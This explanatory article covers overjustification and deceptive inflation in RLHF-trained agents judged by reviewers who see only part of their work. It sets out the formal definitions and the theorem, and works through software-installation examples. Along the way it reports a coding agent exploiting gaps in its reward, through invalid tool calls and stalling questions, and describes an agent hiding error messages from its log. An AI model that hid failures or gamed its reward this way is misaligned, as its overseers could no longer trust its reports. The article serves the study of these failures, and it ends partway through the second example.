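# Overjustification: when AI agents give up task performance to show reviewers their effort

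## How agents come to be trained on what reviewers can see

Overjustification can arise when developers train an AI agent on human approval. An agent is a system that works through a task by taking one action after another, such as running commands on a computer. The reviewers who judge its work usually see only part of it, so the agent can earn more approval by making its good work visible. Sometimes this does more harm than good, as when a user has to wade through a log nobody asked for or the job takes longer than it had to. The reviewers then know more about the work, but the work is worse than it could have been, even if everything the agent shows them is true. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) named this failure and defined it mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

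### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down such a score for most of what people want from an AI system. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a method that replaces the score with a person who compares pieces of behaviour. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude have all used it or a variant. RLHF has four steps.

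1. The agent attempts the task. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the full sequence of states it passes through in one attempt is a *trajectory*.
2. A reviewer looks at two attempts and picks the better one. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), reviewers watched pairs of clips from video games, each 25 agent steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.
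3. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict those picks. In the Atari work it put a number on each moment of play, and training adjusted the numbers until the clip with the higher total tended to be the one reviewers had chosen. A few thousand pairs of clips made up the training set.
4. The agent trains to score well on the reward model, which can grade far more attempts than any person could watch.

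The third step needs a theory of how reviewers choose. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the choice depend on how far apart the two attempts are in total value. If attempt A has value $G_A$ and attempt B has value $G_B$, the reviewer picks A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_A-G_B)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a reviewer who errs less. Set $\beta$ to 1. Two equally good attempts then split the votes evenly, an attempt that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95% of the time. The useful thing is that the formula also runs backwards: from how often reviewers pick A, the reward model can work out the size of A's lead. (A reviewer who never erred would give less away, since the choices would show which attempt was better without showing by how much.)

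With enough comparisons, the reward model recovers the value of every attempt up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Joar Skalse and co-authors. They grant that real people do not choose by this formula, but treat it as a generous assumption because problems in practice are likely to be at least as bad as those that appear when reviewers do follow it.

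However, this result holds only if the reviewer sees the whole trajectory. A reviewer who sees part of it has to guess at the rest, and votes for whichever attempt seems better. The votes therefore reflect how good an attempt looks, so the reward model learns to predict that, and the agent learns to look good. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the agent directly on the comparisons without a reward model, has the same problem.

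### What reviewers miss

The technical term for a reviewer's incomplete view is *partial observability*. It mattered little when people reviewed 1.7-second video game clips, because a clip showed most of what happened in that time. It matters more with agents that work on computers. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT's web browsing, where the system reads pages that the user never sees, the user rates the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings. Lang and colleagues expect the same problem on a larger scale with agents that produce logs thousands of lines long, because checking everything takes more of a person's time as tasks grow.

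Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains on this kind of feedback from daily use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, turns them into rewards, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. When they wrote, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected later agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less, so that the user would judge a complete outcome. They regard that feedback as better, less frequent but "crisper". They may well be right about anything the outcome reveals, since a user can run the finished program and see whether it works. But a user who comes back after four hours knows about the hours in between only from what the agent left on the screen, including whether it tested the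 awkward cases or quietly skipped them.

The same account describes two ways Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed both problems. Neither is a case of overjustification, since Composer wasn't displaying good work, but both came from the same pressure, which is that an agent can learn to exploit whatever its reward fails to cover, even if nobody intended it.

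Users are also letting agents run for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's findings, reports that the longest-running sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes of work between starting and stopping to over 45. Anthropic cautions that duration is an imperfect measure of how closely anyone is watching. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of the study, says that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. These users still supervise the agent, but they no longer look at every step, and an agent might gain by impressing a reviewer who sees only some of its work.

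Whether professional reviewers do better depends on what their employers ask of them. *PADMÉ* (2026), a work on testing automated judges of agents, prints the instructions given to people comparing pairs of agent conversations. The results from the agent's tools and the documents with the rules it had to follow stay closed until the reviewer clicks on them. The instructions tell reviewers to use their best judgment and warn that "it might hurt to think too much." A reviewer who opens nothing will judge the agent largely by its own messages. The reviewers for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for programs that grade computer-using agents, read every screenshot, thought and action before judging. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. That comes closer to full observation, but it takes at least three careful readings per trajectory.

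*LongRCA Bench* (2026) suggests that a reviewer can have the whole log of an agent's run and still not know what happened in it. For the benchmark, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science studied the complete histories of failed agent runs and marked the step where each run first went wrong. Across 310 pairs of judgements on the same runs, the two readers chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Finding the root of a failure is harder than saying which of two attempts went better, so I would not apply these percentages to ordinary comparisons.

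### Showing the work at the work's expense

Lang and colleagues explain overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student can cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the other 45 deciding what to do next, or spend the whole hour on last week's work in far more detail. The advisor learns more from the longer account, but the research suffers because the student came to the meeting for direction. If the student is graded on how good last week's work seemed, the longer account becomes the best strategy every week.

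Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave Filan two childhood examples in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. His parents have told him to clean the house, but he wants to go out and play. He can sweep the dirt under the couch so that they think the house is cleaner than it is, which is known in the paper as *deceptive inflation*. Or he can do the cleaning but carry his broom through the living room, where his parents are watching television, whenever he goes from one room to another, which is overjustification. The detours slow the cleaning and bother his parents, but seeing the broom makes them think better of the cleaning.

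Hiding dirt under the couch makes the parents overestimate the cleaning, whereas showing them the broom raises an estimate that was too low. The formal definitions are based on this difference, measured relative to the best available policy. The detour leaves the parents worse off, but it doesn't reduce the child's reward, which is their estimate of the cleaning.

An agent can end up on that route without planning to and without any idea of what its reviewer is thinking. Emmons and his co-authors deliberately wrote definitions that don't refer to the agent's inner workings and that apply to whatever behaviour trial and error produces. Emmons told Filan that, in the simplest case, RLHF amounts to ranking all the trajectories by the reviewer's estimate and taking the top one. If the most efficient cleaning route never passes the living room, and the parents can't tell it from an afternoon of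 idling, it will rank below the route where they can see the broom, however clean it leaves the house.

The broom helps the child only because the parents doubt that a child out of sight is working hard. If they took the hard work for granted, there would be no low estimate to correct. Filan therefore suggested that overjustification is a downside of worrying about deception, and Emmons agreed that it can be seen that way. In Filan's example, a reviewer who thinks there is an 80% chance that a robot is deceptive gets a robot that overjustifies, while a reviewer who puts the chance at 1% gets a robot that deceives. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why telling reviewers to be more or less suspicious is not a simple fix.

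It also isn't enough for the reviewer to reason well. Emmons described a robot that washes the dishes in a room without a camera. A reviewer with perfectly calibrated expectations still can't tell whether the robot washed them well this time. The robot can provide real evidence by carrying out a clean porcelain plate, but doing so wastes time, leaves the plate in the wrong place and risks dropping it.

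Emmons was reluctant to call this a new danger. People want the work done well and want to know about it, and he thought overjustification showed that these goals can conflict. He also saw some hope in the incentive, because the same training that rewards hiding failures also rewards telling the reviewer about successes.

### Where the name comes from

In psychology, the overjustification effect has a different meaning. It occurs when a person who enjoys an activity comes to expect a reward for it and loses some of the wish to do it for its own sake. In 1971 Edward Deci had two groups work on a puzzle over three days and paid one of them on the second day only. During breaks, the paid group spent more time on the puzzle than the other group on the second day, and less on the third. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied the question in children in 1973, and their findings raised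 concern that school prizes reduce the interest in learning that pupils already have.

Psychologists have long disputed how large the effect is. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) pooled 128 studies and found that rewards reduced people's motivation to continue an activity when they were free to choose. The reduction was 0.40 standard deviations for rewards given for taking part, 0.36 for finishing, and 0.28 for doing well.

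Lang and colleagues call their use of the word "a nod" to this psychological effect, which they describe as people coming to depend on an outside source of motivation to keep working. Emmons explained to Filan that "justification" means correcting a reviewer who thinks too little of the work, and "over" means doing so in a way that makes task performance worse. The psychological effect is a change in motive that appears when the reward stops, whereas the agent in the RLHF model has no enjoyment to lose, and its problem appears while the reward continues. Experiments on pay and puzzles are therefore not evidence for or against overjustification in AI agents.

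## The formal definition and the theorem

Lang and colleagues give every trajectory a true value and a value that the reviewer believes it has. They define both overjustification and deceptive inflation by how the gap between these values changes from one policy to another. Their theorem, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applies when training picks a policy because it looks best, although another policy is better. Under certain conditions, the chosen policy must show at least one of the two failures.

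### The model

At each moment the agent's environment is in some state, such as the current contents of a computer's disk. The agent sees the whole state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. After a fixed number of steps $T$ the attempt ends, and the states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ make up the trajectory $\tau$. The reviewer values each state at $R(s)$. The true value of the trajectory, its *return*, is the sum

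$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later states count for less. The same policy $\pi$ can produce different trajectories on different attempts, so its true performance is the average return, $J(\pi)=\mathbf{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)]$.

Each state produces an observation, such as a line in a log, and the reviewer sees only the sequence of observations $O(\tau)$, which may be the same for several trajectories. Their belief $B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))$ is the probability they give to trajectory $\tau'$ after seeing $O(\tau)$, and the value they put on the work is an average over everything that might have happened:

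$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

The average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over a policy's trajectories is its apparent performance, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

This reviewer knows how good each trajectory would be and can be wrong only about which one happened. The results hold for any belief whose probabilities sum to one, whether careful or foolish. Emmons told Filan that he also had limits of reasoning in mind. A chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect has information about the game that the opponent lacks, even though both are given the same position. The paper doesn't formalize this idea.

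As an example with invented numbers, suppose the parents of the child with the broom think that when they can't see him, there is a 40% chance he is cleaning and a 60% chance he is idling.

| What the child does | True value $G$ | What the parents see | Believed value $G_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans by the shortest route | 10 | Nothing | 4 |
| Idles in another room | 0 | Nothing | 4 |
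| Cleans, with detours past the television | 8 | A child with a broom | 8 |

### Why training maximises apparent performance

The parents can only vote on what they believe, so $G_{\text{obs}}$ replaces $G$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\beta=1$, they prefer the detours to the shortest route in about 98% of comparisons, compared with about 12% if they could see everything.

The reward model works backwards from the votes as if the reviewer had seen everything, so what it takes for the difference in true value between attempts A and B is really a difference in believed value:

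$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=G_{\text{obs}}(A)-G_{\text{obs}}(B)$$

Here $P(A\succ B)$ is the probability that the reviewer picks A. If we hold B fixed and vary A over all trajectories, we recover $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. An agent that trains on this reward model maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is $J_{\text{obs}}$. We can't tell from the votes whether parents enjoy the sight of a broom or dislike it but take it as a sign of cleaning.

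The same sum can be grouped differently. Let $B^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the reviewer gives to $\tau$ on average, when policy $\pi$ is producing the work, and let $P^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that $\tau$ really happens. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau),\qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\sum_\tau B^\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

A policy scores well on $J$ by making good trajectories likely, and on $J_{\text{obs}}$ by making the reviewer think they are likely.

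Lang and colleagues also checked whether a different voting rule would let the reviewer avoid the problem, and found a case where no consistent rule makes the agent prefer the best action. The agent chooses between actions a, b and c, each of which normally leads to an end state of the same name. States b and c look identical to the reviewer, while a looks different. Action c is the best choice, but it occasionally leads to state a instead. Votes that depend only on appearance must give states b and c the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a, the agent chooses b, which always leads to state b. If it is lower, the agent chooses a.

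### Two errors and two definitions

For a single trajectory, the overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+(\tau)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max(0,\;G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

At most one of them is above zero for a given trajectory, but their averages over a policy's trajectories, $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, can both be above zero, because the reviewer may be too generous about some attempts and too harsh about others. When every answer is either right or wrong and the reviewer is always certain, $\bar E^+$ is the probability of a false positive and $\bar E^-$ the probability of a false negative.

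Either error can increase or decrease, which makes four kinds of behaviour. Lang and colleagues call an increase in either error misleading and a decrease informing. The table shows how each change affects apparent performance when the quality of the work stays the same.

| Change | Effect on the reviewer | Example | Apparent performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation rises | Misleads | Sweeping dirt under the couch | Rises |
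| Overestimation falls | Informs | Pulling out the couch to show the dirt | Falls |
| Underestimation rises | Misleads | Hiding the broom after cleaning | Falls |
| Underestimation falls | Informs | Carrying the broom past the television | Rises |

Training on $J_{\text{obs}}$ therefore favours raising overestimation and lowering underestimation. The two definitions pick out the harmful versions, compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

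A policy $\pi$ exhibits **deceptive inflation** relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A policy $\pi$ exhibits **overjustification** relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second conditions differ because misleading the reviewer is objectionable when the agent gains from it, whereas informing the reviewer is objectionable only when it worsens task performance. The child who takes the detours meets the definition of overjustification relative to the shortest route, because his parents' underestimation falls from 6 to 0 while the true value of the afternoon falls from 10 to 8.

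The formal definition requires only that underestimation and true performance both fall, not that showing the work caused the loss. The idle child meets it without having shown anybody anything. When a child idles instead of cleaning by the shortest route, true value falls from 10 to 0, and underestimation again falls from 6 to 0, because he has done no good work for his parents to underestimate. (He doesn't count as deceptively inflating, since his apparent performance is no higher.) Similarly, in one of Lang and colleagues' installation experiments, the agent skips a package it should have installed, and they record both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Evidence of overjustification in the ordinary sense therefore has to show that the agent made its work more visible and that doing so lowered its performance.

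The reviewer doesn't have to end up with an accurate picture either. In another of the paper's examples, actions a and b look alike to the reviewer, and so do c and d. Action a is the best of the four, but b is disastrous, so the reviewer assigns a low value to anything that looks like either one. Training selects c. The reviewer still underestimates c, because it might have been the worse action d, but by much less than a. The agent has given up value to be underestimated less. With other values for the four actions, training selects the best one even though the reviewer overestimates it. The reviewer's errors about a policy therefore don't show whether it is the right one, so the definitions have to compare policies.

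### The theorem and its proof

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true performance $J$, and $\hat\pi$ a policy selected by training on partial observations. Theorem 4.5 applies when each state always produces the same observation, $\pi^*$ does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and $\hat\pi$ does not maximize $J$. Under these conditions, $\hat\pi$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to $\pi^*$.

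The proof starts from a single trajectory. If the reviewer overestimates it by some amount, then $E^+$ equals that amount and $E^-$ is zero. If the reviewer underestimates it, $E^-$ equals the shortfall and $E^+$ is zero. If the reviewer is right, both are zero. In every case

$$E^+(\tau)-E^-(\tau)=G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)$$

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that a policy produces gives

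$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

Now compare the two policies. Training selects $\hat\pi$ because it has the highest apparent performance, and $\pi^*$ doesn't reach that maximum, so $J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. Since $\pi^*$ has the best true performance and $\hat\pi$ doesn't, $J(\hat\pi)<J(\pi^*)$. The gain in appearance and the loss in value are both positive, so their sum is too:

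$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]>0$$

Collect the terms by policy:

$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]-\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)\big]>0$$

Each bracket is now a difference between apparent and true performance, which equals $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ for that policy. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$\big[\bar E^+(\hat\pi)-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\hat\pi)\big]>0$$

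Since the two brackets have a positive sum, at least one of them must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation has risen, and since $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen, $\hat\pi$ exhibits deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has fallen, and since $J$ has also fallen, $\hat\pi$ exhibits overjustification.

The same algebra shows how much the parents' underestimation falls. When the child takes the detours, the value he appears to achieve rises by 4 and the value he actually achieves falls by 2, so the underestimation falls by 4 + 2 = 6.

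*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result with one quantity, the evaluation error $J_{\text{obs}}-J$. An inferior policy can appear optimal only if this error moves in its favour by enough to make up for the lost value. This is correct and more compact, but the paper calls the agent's gain a "deceptive advantage", while the child with the broom gains his by correcting an error, moving his evaluation error from −6 to 0. You can't tell from this one quantity whether the reviewer ends up deceived or better informed.

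Suppose the parents were certain that an unseen child is always cleaning. Idling would then look as good as cleaning by the shortest route, with a believed value of 10 for both, so training would not favor either. If training produced idling, overestimation would rise by 10 while apparent performance stayed the same and underestimation stayed at zero, so neither definition would apply even though the parents had been fooled. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that $\pi^*$ look worse than $\hat\pi$. A restatement in Lang and colleagues' appendix drops that requirement and, taken literally, fails here. Filan raised a related possibility with Emmons, that a robot could ask what its user wants, ignore the answer, and do whatever is easiest among the actions that look the same.

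### What the assumptions leave out

The algebra in the proof works for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, however they were chosen. Filan suggested that the problem would arise even if people picked whatever looked good to them, without any robot trying to please them. Emmons thought that the mathematics would probably hold without RLHF but wanted to check. It does, because the paper proves the comparison between two policies as a separate lemma that does not involve training. The assumptions establish that RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

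One of these is that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same. Two different states can still look alike, but the assumption excludes a reviewer who spot-checks random pages of a log. It also excludes reviewers like those in *PADMÉ*, who could choose whether to open the agent's tool results, since two people might then see different things in the same run. In such cases the frequency of votes is an average over different views, and the log-odds of an average aren't the average of the log-odds, so the reward model no longer recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. The proof doesn't cover these cases, though there is no reason to think the reward model would recover $G$ instead.

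The theorem also assumes unlimited comparison data, which rules out failures caused by limited data. With only a few thousand comparisons, a reward model can misjudge trajectories unlike any that reviewers saw, and an agent can exploit those mistakes whatever the reviewers believe. Disagreement between reviewers is ruled out too, because the theorem assumes a single reviewer with fixed values.

It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the votes faithfully, which might be too pessimistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) confirms that classical RLHF infers $G_{\text{obs}}$, but points out that research on weak-to-strong generalization starts from the same situation. In that research, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and researchers hope that the stronger model's own learning tendencies will lead it to $G$ despite the faulty labels.

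A related simplification is that the reward model can give a whole trajectory any score, without deriving it from values for individual states. Emmons told Filan that an agent that did infer values for states might work out that reviewers liked the clean room and not the display, and then clean without displaying. Whether it can depends on whether the comparisons vary enough to separate the effect of the clean room from that of the display.

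The theorem's $\hat\pi$ is also exactly optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$, which real training doesn't achieve. Emmons said the paper leaves open how imperfectly trained policies behave. A half-trained agent may well have improved in both appearance and value since training began, in which case comparing it with the policy it started from would reveal neither failure. The lemma applies to it only when it looks better than the reference policy but does worse.

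In the model, observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. This is the restriction that matters most for today's agents, because it affects how the model handles their reports. Lang and colleagues say it excludes an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely tells them the money is growing. A coding agent that ends a task by summarizing what it did is also reporting on its own work, honestly or not. One way to include the summary in the model is to treat it as part of the state, as a file on disk that the reviewer reads. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* lets the observation depend on the agent's actions as well as the states. The algebra works either way, because it needs only a true value and a believed value for each trajectory. But the reviewer's belief then has to include how far to trust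 the agent's words, which is harder to specify than how to interpret an empty log.

Reviewers may also be unsure about what hasn't happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong wherever people are very uncertain, whether about the present or the future. For example, someone who rates advice before acting on it doesn't yet know its consequences. In Lang and colleagues' model, the reviewer judges a finished trajectory, so the model covers this case only if the trajectory includes those consequences.

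### When the reviewer knows the policy

The problem disappears if the reviewer knows exactly which policy produced the work and reasons perfectly from what they see. Lang and colleagues show in an appendix that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$ for every policy. Suppose a child tosses a coin each afternoon to decide whether to clean out of sight or idle, where cleaning is worth 10 and idling 0. If his parents know about the coin, they value each such afternoon at 5. Their estimate is 5 too low when he cleans and 5 too high when he idles, so it is right on average. If he cleans every time, they know that too and value each afternoon at 10. The shortest route now scores 10 and the detours score 8, so he no longer gains by taking detours to show his effort.

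The general argument has the same form. If the reviewer forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the true policy, averaging those beliefs over everything the reviewer might see gives the true probabilities. So $B^\pi$ equals $P^\pi$, and the sums for $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are identical. The reviewer could even calculate the policy's average return directly, without any observations.

This condition is much stronger than having well-calibrated expectations. Parents who correctly believe that 40% of unseen children are cleaning will still assign a value of 4 to their own child's afternoon, however hard he works, because their belief doesn't change when his policy does. In training, the policy changes constantly and nobody tells the reviewer how.

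Filan saw an equilibrium problem in this, since the reviewer's beliefs help produce the agent they are supposed to describe. Emmons said the team had thought about treating the belief function as a move in a game, which they called "strategically choosing B". Reviewers would interpret observations in whatever way led to the best trained agent, whether or not it was accurate. He was confident that some choices work better than others. The cleaning example shows a limit to this approach, though. If the parents' trust rises above 80%, the agent no longer gains by taking detours, but idling still scores exactly as well as cleaning. No belief could help unless the parents could see some difference between the two.

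### Intention

The definitions ignore the agent's inner workings, so they rely on outward signs of deception. Lang and colleagues follow Peter Park and co-authors, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A rise in $\bar E^+$ represents the false beliefs, and a rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$ represents the pursuit of something other than the truth. Other researchers, such as Ward and co-authors, make intention part of their definitions.

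Because the definition leaves out intention, a policy's classification depends partly on how well the reviewer reasons. When Filan asked about this, Emmons imagined a robot that innocently opens the refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes, for no good reason, that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot may count as deceptive because of that person's mistake. Emmons thought the definition matched ordinary usage best when applied to the outcome of training. A robot that opens the door once has done nothing wrong, but if opening the door reliably earns a thumbs-up, training will teach the robot to keep doing it.

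Training can also lead an agent to show reviewers something it didn't cause. Lang and colleagues describe an environment that sometimes starts in a good state by luck. A reviewer who doesn't know about the luck would think less of the result, so the agent takes a path that reveals the lucky start but is worse for the reviewer.

### The choice of reference policy

Both definitions compare a policy with a reference, and Emmons told Filan that the team went through several versions before choosing the truly best policy as the reference. In one of their thought experiments, a robot that stands still leaves its owner ignorant of the name on page 79 of a telephone book, while a robot that reads the book aloud would leave the owner better informed. It would be odd to accuse the stationary robot of deception. Measuring errors only in estimated value solves part of this problem, since the owner presumably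 doesn't care about page 79. Using the best policy as the reference solves the rest, because the robot is then compared with an agent that gets the job done rather than one that teaches as much as possible.

Filan saw a problem with this choice, because the best policy might also happen to teach people a great deal, including things that are hard to convey. A trained agent that explained less could then count as deceptive for failing to match an ideal that nobody knows how to build. Emmons replied that he and his coauthors had considered letting users of the definition choose any reference, such as a helpful agent without the exceptional teaching skills. They decided against publishing it that way because changing the reference alters the definition's meaning so much that people could easily mislead themselves. He still thought other sensible references were possible.

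Filan also asked whether the theorem would still hold with another reference. Emmons believed it would not, and Filan suggested that listeners find a small counterexample as an exercise. The cleaning example is one if idling is the reference. Going from idling to cleaning with detours past the television, overestimation falls from 4 to 0, underestimation stays at 0, and true value rises from 0 to 8. The child with the broom shows neither failure relative to an idle child, although he overjustifies relative to a child who cleans by the shortest route.

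This matters when measuring overjustification in a real agent, because nobody knows what the best possible policy would have done. The agent has to be compared with an available substitute, such as an earlier version or the same agent with a shorter report. The definition still applies, and the lemma still guarantees one of the two failures if the substitute does better work and looks worse. But finding no overjustification relative to a poor substitute is weak evidence, since even the child with the broom doesn't overjustify relative to a child who does nothing.

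## Two worked examples with numbers

Lang and colleagues built two small examples about installing software that show how serious either failure can be. In both, an agent runs commands in a terminal, and the reviewer sees only a log of the output. The agent should install one package and then decide what to do about a second.

### The verbose log

The first package is Python, and the second is NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Once Python is installed, the agent can stop there, install NumPy with the default settings, or install it with the "verbose" option. The default settings log only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The verbose option fills the log with details that the reviewer would rather not read.

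The paper's formulas imply that NumPy is worth 5 points to the reviewer, a failed attempt subtracts 1 point, and the verbose log subtracts $r$ points from a successful installation. Python's value is the same whichever option the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and setting it to 1 simplifies the sums. Let $b$ be the reviewer's trust in silence, meaning the probability they give to NumPy having been installed successfully and silently when the log mentions only Python.

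| What happens after Python | True value | What the log shows | Believed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy installs silently | 6 | Python only | $1+5b$ |
| NumPy installs with the verbose log | $6-r$ | Python and a long NumPy log | $6-r$ |
| The installation fails | 0 | Python and an error | 0 |
| The agent stops | 1 | Python only | $1+5b$ |

The first and last rows have the same believed value because they produce the same log. Given that log, the reviewer assigns probability $b$ to a value of 6 and probability $1-b$ to a value of 1, so the believed value is $6b + (1-b) = 1+5b$.

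Now suppose that half of all attempts succeed, that the verbose log lowers performance by 1 point, and that the reviewer has little trust in silence ($b=0.1$). Averaging over success and failure gives the true and apparent performance of each policy.

| Policy | True performance $J$ | Apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Install silently | 3 | 0.75 |
| Install with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
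| Stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 |

Training selects the verbose log, which lowers true performance from 3 to 2.5. The agent installs NumPy as often as it would have done silently, so the whole loss comes from the log. This meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the reviewer's average underestimation falls from 2.25 to 0 while true performance also falls.

With $\beta=1$, this reviewer prefers the verbose success to the silent one in about 97% of comparisons, despite disliking the log, because the reviewer thinks the silent agent probably never installed NumPy.

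### Where trust changes the outcome

The agent prefers the verbose log to stopping as long as it looks better, which means

$$p(6-r)>1+5b$$

where $p$ is the chance that an installation succeeds. Solving for $b$ gives the switching point:

$$b<\frac{p(6-r)-1}{5}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $r=1$, the right-hand side is $(2.5-1)/5=0.3$. A reviewer whose trust in silence is below 0.3 gets the verbose log, and one whose trust is above 0.3 gets an agent that stops after Python.

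The switching point depends on $r$, the number of points the log subtracts for being annoying. With half of attempts succeeding, it is $0.4-0.1r$, so it falls to 0.2 if the log subtracts 2 points and to zero if the log subtracts 4. An agent can therefore learn a habit that loses many more points than the one in the table. If the log subtracts 3 points and the reviewer's trust is 0.05, the verbose installation still looks better than stopping, by 1.5 to 1.25, and choosing it loses 1.5 of the 2 points that attempting NumPy silently would have added. The loss can't reach the full 2 points, because stopping would look better before then.

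No value of $b$ leads training to the silent installation. A successful silent installation looks exactly like stopping, and a failed one looks worse, so stopping has the higher apparent performance unless the installation never fails. Under the best policy, silence would mean success, because every failure leaves an error in the log. But a reviewer who trusted silence almost completely for this reason would reward any agent that stopped after Python.

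In this example the suspicious reviewer also ends up with the better agent. The overjustifying agent's verbose installation is worth 2.5, while a trusting reviewer would train an agent that stops, which is worth 1.

### Stopping also counts as overjustification

If the reviewer's trust rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, a log that mentions only Python looks worth 5.5. Stopping therefore has an apparent performance of 5.5, compared with 2.75 for the silent installation and 2.5 for the verbose one. Training therefore selects stopping, and true performance falls from 3 to 1.

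This is deceptive inflation, because the reviewer overestimates the agent's work by 4.5 points and wouldn't have overestimated the silent installation at all. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation in the text of their appendix, but in their table of results they also mark it as overjustification, although the agent has displayed nothing.

The reason is that the reviewer would have slightly undervalued the best policy. Even with trust at 0.9, they value a silent success at 5.5 when it is worth 6. Half of the attempts succeed, so the average underestimation is 0.25. If the agent stops, the reviewer has no good work to undervalue, and the error disappears, as it did for the idle child.

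Compared with the silent installation, stopping gains 2.75 points in appearance and loses 2 in true value, for a total of 4.75. The rise in overestimation accounts for 4.5 of those points, and the fall in underestimation accounts for 0.25. The overjustification label therefore depends on about a twentieth of the total. The verbose log gains 1.75 points in appearance and loses 0.5 in true value, and the fall in underestimation accounts for all 2.25.

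The same thing happens at every level of trust short of certainty. The reviewer undervalues a silent success at least slightly, and never undervalues the two alternatives, flooding the log and doing nothing. Since both alternatives are also worse, any wrong choice in this example counts as overjustification.

The published definition is wider than the account Emmons gave Filan. Emmons described the second condition as giving up true reward "in order to be doing this", meaning to correct the reviewer's low estimate. The verbose log meets that condition, but stopping doesn't. Comparing the silent and verbose installations isolates the reward lost by displaying effort, because they succeed equally often and differ only in the log, whereas an agent that stops has changed the work itself.

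### An installation that will probably fail

In the second example, the agent installs a driver for an Nvidia graphics card and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its cards. It can install CUDA in the ordinary way, which logs both success and failure. It can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that the log records a success but not a failure. Or it can skip CUDA.

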